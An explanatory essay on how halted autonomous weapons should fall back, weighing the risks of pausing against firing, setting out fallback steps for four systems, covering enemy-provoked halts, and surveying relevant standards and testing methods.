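*q* / (1 − *q*) > (*D* / *r*) × (*H* / *F*)

Engineers can estimate *D* and *r* with calculations and trials. The ratio *H* / *F* compares one group of deaths with another, and no trial can settle it.

The threshold depends heavily on the time available. Against the slow missile, a 30-second pause adds only about 0.006 to the leak probability, so pausing is better if *q* is above roughly 1%. Against the fast missile, a 20-second pause leaves no time for any shot, and the threshold rises to about 65% if *r* stays at one half.

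### What is at stake on each side

The table keeps *D* at 0.21 and *r* at 0.5 and measures losses in deaths. Every mistaken shot counts as fatal, which slightly favours pausing.

| Case | *F* | *H* | Pause if *q* is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warship that might shoot a two-seat friendly jet | 2 | 37, as on USS Stark | 89% |
| Battery that might shoot an airliner carrying 200 people | 200 | 37 | 7% |
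| Unoccupied drone that might shoot a two-seat friendly jet | 2 | 0.1 | 2% |

The 0.1 in the last row means that the commander considers losing the drone a tenth as bad as a death. Anyone who counts only lives would set this value to zero, and the drone would then always pause.

A battery near a civil air route will meet other aircraft as well as airliners. If one mistaken track in ten is an airliner and the rest are two-seat jets, *F* averages about 22 and the threshold rises from 7% to 42%. *F* therefore depends on the weapon's location and the time of day. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* proposes that commanders divide the operating area into cells, each with a limit on autonomy that applies for a set time and is lower if the cell contains a hospital. A similar map could set a halted weapon's fallback, making it stricter while airliners are flying and looser after the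 authorities close the airspace.

The warship's threshold depends on how heavily different people's deaths are weighted. A captain who thinks that killing a friendly aircrew is three times as bad as losing the same number of sailors to the enemy would set *F* at 6, and the threshold would fall from 89% to 72%. Comparing average losses can also favour shots that most people would refuse to take. If a hit would kill 300 sailors, the formula favours firing at once at a track with a 35% chance of being an airliner carrying 200 people. A navy that rejects this needs a fixed ceiling on *q* for airliners, regardless of the formula's result.

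### The halt makes *q* harder to estimate

In normal service, a navy could estimate *q* by counting how often its software has labelled friendly aircraft as missiles. After a halt, those counts may no longer apply, because they come from a weapon that was working and the crew has just seen evidence that this one may not be.

Suppose that during a raid, 5% of the tracks a sound weapon labels as missiles are harmless, compared with 60% for a faulty weapon. One weapon in a hundred is faulty on a given day. Crews halt a faulty weapon on 80% of days and a sound one on 1%, usually because a person made a mistake. Over 10,000 days of service, crews would halt faulty weapons 80 times and sound ones 99 times. A halted weapon therefore has a 45% chance of being faulty, and *q*, the chance that a track it labels as a missile is harmless, is about 30%, compared with less than 6% before the halt.

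That is almost exactly the threshold for *F* = *H*, so small changes in the assumptions reverse the decision. If crews halt sound weapons on 3% of days, *q* after a halt is about 17% and the weapon should fire. If they halt them on 0.3% of days, *q* is about 45% and it should pause. Real figures of this kind are not public. One incident can also involve both machine faults and human error. *Five minutes of chaos* reports that rushed training and failed equipment both contributed to the USS Gettysburg shooting.

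Often the designer doesn't need a precise figure. The whole range from 17% to 45% lies below the warship's threshold of 89% and above the drone's 2%, so the warship should fire and the drone should pause wherever the true figure falls in that range. A poor estimate does the most harm when the stakes on the two sides are similar.

The fault can also change *D*, since pausing gives up little if a bad radar would make the interceptors miss anyway. A crew that knew the cause of the halt could estimate both *q* and *D* much better. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends "cognitive instrumentation", built-in recording of what the software perceived and how it reached a decision, which can help distinguish a sensor fault from a coding error or poor training data. The guidebook warns that the volume of data may be overwhelming,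 so a crew under attack would need a one-line summary.

Otherwise, the crew has to rely on information that the fault can't have affected, such as whether friendly aircraft are due back and whether another ship's radar shows the same track.

### Four systems

The steps in the table run from least to most restrained. A weapon can move down a step automatically, but only a person should be able to move it up, because moving up restores some of the authority that the halt removed.

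| System | Fallbacks, in order | Condition for moving down a step | What remains a judgement about values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ship's close-in gun | 1. Fires automatically only at objects on course to hit the ship. 2. Holds fire while tracking, with a one-button release. 3. Switches off. | To 2: a friendly aircraft is due within the gun's range, or the gun's own radar is suspect. To 3: the gun endangers its own crew. | How much risk the sailors should bear to protect a friendly aircrew |
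| Area air-defence battery | 1. Fires automatically only at objects on ballistic paths, and a person approves every other shot. 2. A person approves every shot. 3. Stands down. | To 2: another radar contradicts the battery's tracks. To 3: a neighbouring battery without the same fault can cover the area. | How to weigh airline passengers against the people the battery protects |
| Loitering munition | 1. Drops its target and circles. 2. Flies to an approved crash site. 3. Disarms itself and comes down at once. | To 2: it has only enough power left to reach the site with its reserve intact. To 3: it can't reach the site or can't trust its position. | How much a missed target matters compared with the risk to people near it |
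| Uncrewed fighter | 1. Holds fire and stays with the crewed aircraft it accompanies. 2. Flies to a holding area. 3. Returns. 4. Ditches at sea. | To 2: it loses contact with those aircraft, or nobody answers in time. To 3: its fuel falls to the level needed to get home. To 4: it can't reach an approved airfield. | Whether to risk losing the aircraft, and whether the crewed jets beside it count as something it defends |

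The gun keeps some automatic fire because a pause so close to the ship gives up a lot of protection and catches few mistakes. If a five-second pause gives up the gun's whole 0.5 chance of stopping a missile and catches only one mistake in ten, with two lives at risk in a jet and 37 on the ship, pausing is better only if *q* is above 99%. When the ship's own helicopter is coming in to land, though, the gun should hold fire, because the crew knows that a track on the helicopter's path is almost certainly friendly. Someone must then remember to move the gun back up a step, so the console should prompt the crew as soon as the helicopter lands, to avoid a lapse like the one on INS Hanit.

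Requiring a person's approval makes more sense for the battery than for the gun, because the battery usually has more time and can hit aircraft much further away. The exception for ballistic paths depends on the radar working correctly, so the exception should end as soon as another radar contradicts the first.

The Cipher Brief argues that requiring a person to approve every interception in a saturation attack can lead to more deaths than supervised automatic fire. The numbers from the earlier examples support this. If 30 slow drones come into view together 5 km out, the battery has 58 seconds and needs 8 of them to react. In the remaining 50 seconds, a supervisor who answers one prepared question every 15 seconds can rule on only three drones. For the other 27, *D* is close to the battery's full chance of stopping a drone. A battery that expects such raids needs a way to approve a whole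 group of tracks with one decision, or a first step that also allows automatic fire at drones in a sector closed to friendly aircraft.

For the loitering munition, *D* is the chance that the target escapes during the wait, and *H* is the harm it would then do. If half of such targets escape, each escape leads to two deaths on average, the pause catches half of the mistakes, and a mistaken attack would hit a bus carrying 30 people, then the threshold is about 6%, so the munition should usually wait. The last step of its fallback is the least satisfactory, because a disarmed munition that comes down at once may fall on somebody. Planners can reduce that risk by choosing a holding area over empty ground.

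An uncrewed fighter is a jet-powered armed drone that may fly with crewed fighters. If nothing else depends on it, *H* is only the aircraft, and it can turn away or release decoys without shooting at anyone. If it is protecting a pilot, *H* includes the pilot, and the threshold goes back up towards the 30% of the first example. Aircraft still shoot down friendly aircraft by mistake, and on 6 December 2026 the US military confirmed that this had happened to an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz (Phillips, 2026, *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*). A designer might reasonably forbid a halted uncrewed fighter ever to fire at other aircraft, and accept that the pilots beside it will sometimes lose its protection when they need it.

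### When the enemy causes the halt

An enemy that can trigger a halt with decoys or jamming can time it to coincide with an attack. The comparison so far has not accounted for this, because it treated halts as accidents.

In the earlier example of a ship that can engage ten fast missiles at once, a 10-second pause let about three through instead of one. Without the pause, the attacker would have to fire about 33 missiles to get three hits. A trick that reliably causes a 10-second pause therefore saves the attacker about 23 missiles.

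An enemy who provokes a halt to cover an attack also misleads anyone using the formula. The halt makes the crew think the weapon is probably faulty, so they raise their estimate of *q*. But the next track is then more likely than usual to be a real missile, so the true *q* has gone down.

Crews may not be able to tell when an enemy has caused a halt. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), researchers interfered with a sensor on a working military ground vehicle and forced it into an emergency stop that looked like an ordinary fault. The experiment doesn't show how easily an enemy could do the same to an air-defence battery, because the vehicle was not a weapon holding its fire.

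In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli addresses the objection that if jamming reduces what a weapon may do, the enemy will jam continuously to create a safe area for itself. Oktenli replies that leaving a weapon with full authority when its evidence is poor "simply converts uncertainty into permission," and that the weapon should lose only the permissions whose evidence has failed and keep others, such as tracking, moving and relaying data. That reply is convincing for a loitering munition, which can do useful work without attacking, but a ship's gun that may only track is no use against a missile.

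The essay also describes a less demanding tactic, jamming in short bursts. If a weapon regains full permission as soon as one reading looks normal, the enemy can switch the weapon's authority on and off. Oktenli's rule is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". The evidence needed for recovery varies from weapon to weapon. A halt that only a person can lift prevents this switching, but repeated bursts could still wear out the supervisor with requests. A second halt for the same reason should therefore be added to the first request instead of creating a new one.

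Commanders can also make provoked halts less valuable to an enemy by halting one unit instead of every unit of the same type, so that fooling one battery doesn't disarm the whole region. This works only if the other units don't share the fault. A compromise is to halt the unit that made the mistake and have the others ask for approval only for the kind of track it got wrong.

Designers can also keep time limits secret. An enemy who knows that a gun waits 15 seconds before calling a second officer can plan an attack around that delay. An enemy can still learn a secret limit by provoking several halts and timing them. Varying the limit helps, but there is little room to vary it against a fast missile. Secret limits are also harder for outsiders to check, so the legal and technical reviewers who approve the weapon need to see them.

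Overlapping defences are the most dependable response and the most expensive. If another weapon covers the same area, the enemy has to disable both at the same time. The second weapon should use a different type of sensor so that one decoy can't fool both.

### What the standards offer

The main published standard is IEEE 7009, which the engineering association IEEE (2024) describes as a practical baseline of methods and tools for fail-safe mechanisms in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. It is free to download. Wallace, who chairs its working group, calls it a "requirement-based framework" in *A Brief Introduction To The Evidence Base*. A longer description of IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* mentions procedures for certifying a system's ability to fail safely "on a scale from weak to strong". IEEE's abstract of the finished standard doesn't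 mention a scale, so a certificate may not come with a grade.

A related IEEE project, the *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, is closer to the problem of a halted weapon. It will cover how people can intervene when a system behaves abnormally. IEEE approved the project in November 2024 and has not yet published the standard. Wallace's list of search terms for a first extension of IEEE 7009 includes "near miss" and "learn from incident". These topics would suit weapons well, since navies seldom publish their near misses.

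Several other documents cover parts of the job:

- ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) includes the use of safety functions without AI to guard equipment that AI controls. The geometric self-defence rule, which checks whether an object is on course to hit the ship, could be such a function.
- ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) deals with whether a controller can observe a system's state, change it and take over.
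- ISO (2024) has published test methods for automated cars that stop themselves, including how a person takes over and how the car resumes afterwards.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) offers the most useful template for a fallback. For each strategy that leads to a fail-safe state, it requires designers to record what triggers the strategy, how quickly it must take effect, the state it should reach, how reliably it gets there and the greatest damage they will accept on the way. For the loitering munition, the entry might say that if no answer has come by minute 23.6, the fallback must take effect within one second and leave the munition disarmed in an approved field 999 times in 1,000, with damage to the field as the worst acceptable harm. To complete the entry, somebody must write down part of *F* before the weapon enters service. None of these general documents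 can supply the limit on damage, because it depends on the war, the place and the people at risk.

### Testing a fallback before use

The Pentagon's testing guidebook describes two methods that apply directly. The first is failure path testing, in which testers deliberately feed a system bad inputs, cut its network or overload its computer, and check that its fallbacks work. The second is repeating those tests after every software change, since an update to the targeting software could accidentally disable a fallback. Nobody can list every way a complex system might fail, so passing shows only that the fallback handles the failures the testers thought of.

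The other method, runtime assurance, surrounds the complicated program with a simple, predictable one that can steer it into a fail-safe condition. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, defining the safety boundary is a significant challenge. It is especially hard for an air-defence weapon, because holding fire during an attack is not safe. The outer program would have to choose from the weapon's list of fallbacks, using possibly wrong information about friendly traffic and incoming missiles.

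A drone that only has to get home is easier to test. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes work on a drone that inspects underground mines, where it can lose its signal and has no satellite navigation. The engineers enabled it to retrace its path and land by itself. They listed the hazards, including an explosion in the mine, derived safety requirements from them, looked for faults that could disable several parts at once, and tested the drone in simulation and in a laboratory. The same steps would suit a loitering munition's flight to a crash site, although the munition may face deliberate jamming, which the mine drone does not.

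A fallback that has to be very reliable must be tested in simulation. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 halts, testers need about 3,000 halts in a row without a failure, far more than any navy could stage at sea. But simulation can miss problems. In another project that Farrell and colleagues describe, a robot arm for catching space debris met its requirements in simulation, and the physical hardware then showed that those requirements were inadequate. Testers can run the thousands of halts in simulation and use a smaller number of live trials to check that the simulation behaves like the real weapon.

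The test cases also have to be new to the people who built the weapon. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires an independent set of test data that developers never see, including situations unlike those in the training data. For a fallback, this could mean recordings of damaged transponders, returning aircraft and real raids. The manual doesn't yet cover generative AI or software trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, so testers have no equivalent procedure to follow for a weapon that uses either.

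An opposing team should try to make the fallback fail too. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that testers plot what the weapon is permitted to do, second by second, while the team jams and deceives it. The plot would show whether the weapon's authority shrinks when it should, returns too early or switches back and forth. For a halted weapon, testers could also plot how many incoming missiles it could still have stopped at each moment. Otherwise, a fallback could pass because it never shoots a friendly aircraft, even if it leaves the ship defenceless.

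Finally, the tests need real crews. Testers can surprise supervisors with halts late in a long watch, with friendly and hostile tracks mixed together, and measure how long the answers take and how many mistakes a pause catches. Those measurements supply *r* and part of *D*. They will probably be too optimistic, because a crew in a test expects something to happen, so a designer should base the weapon's time limits on the slower answers instead of the average.
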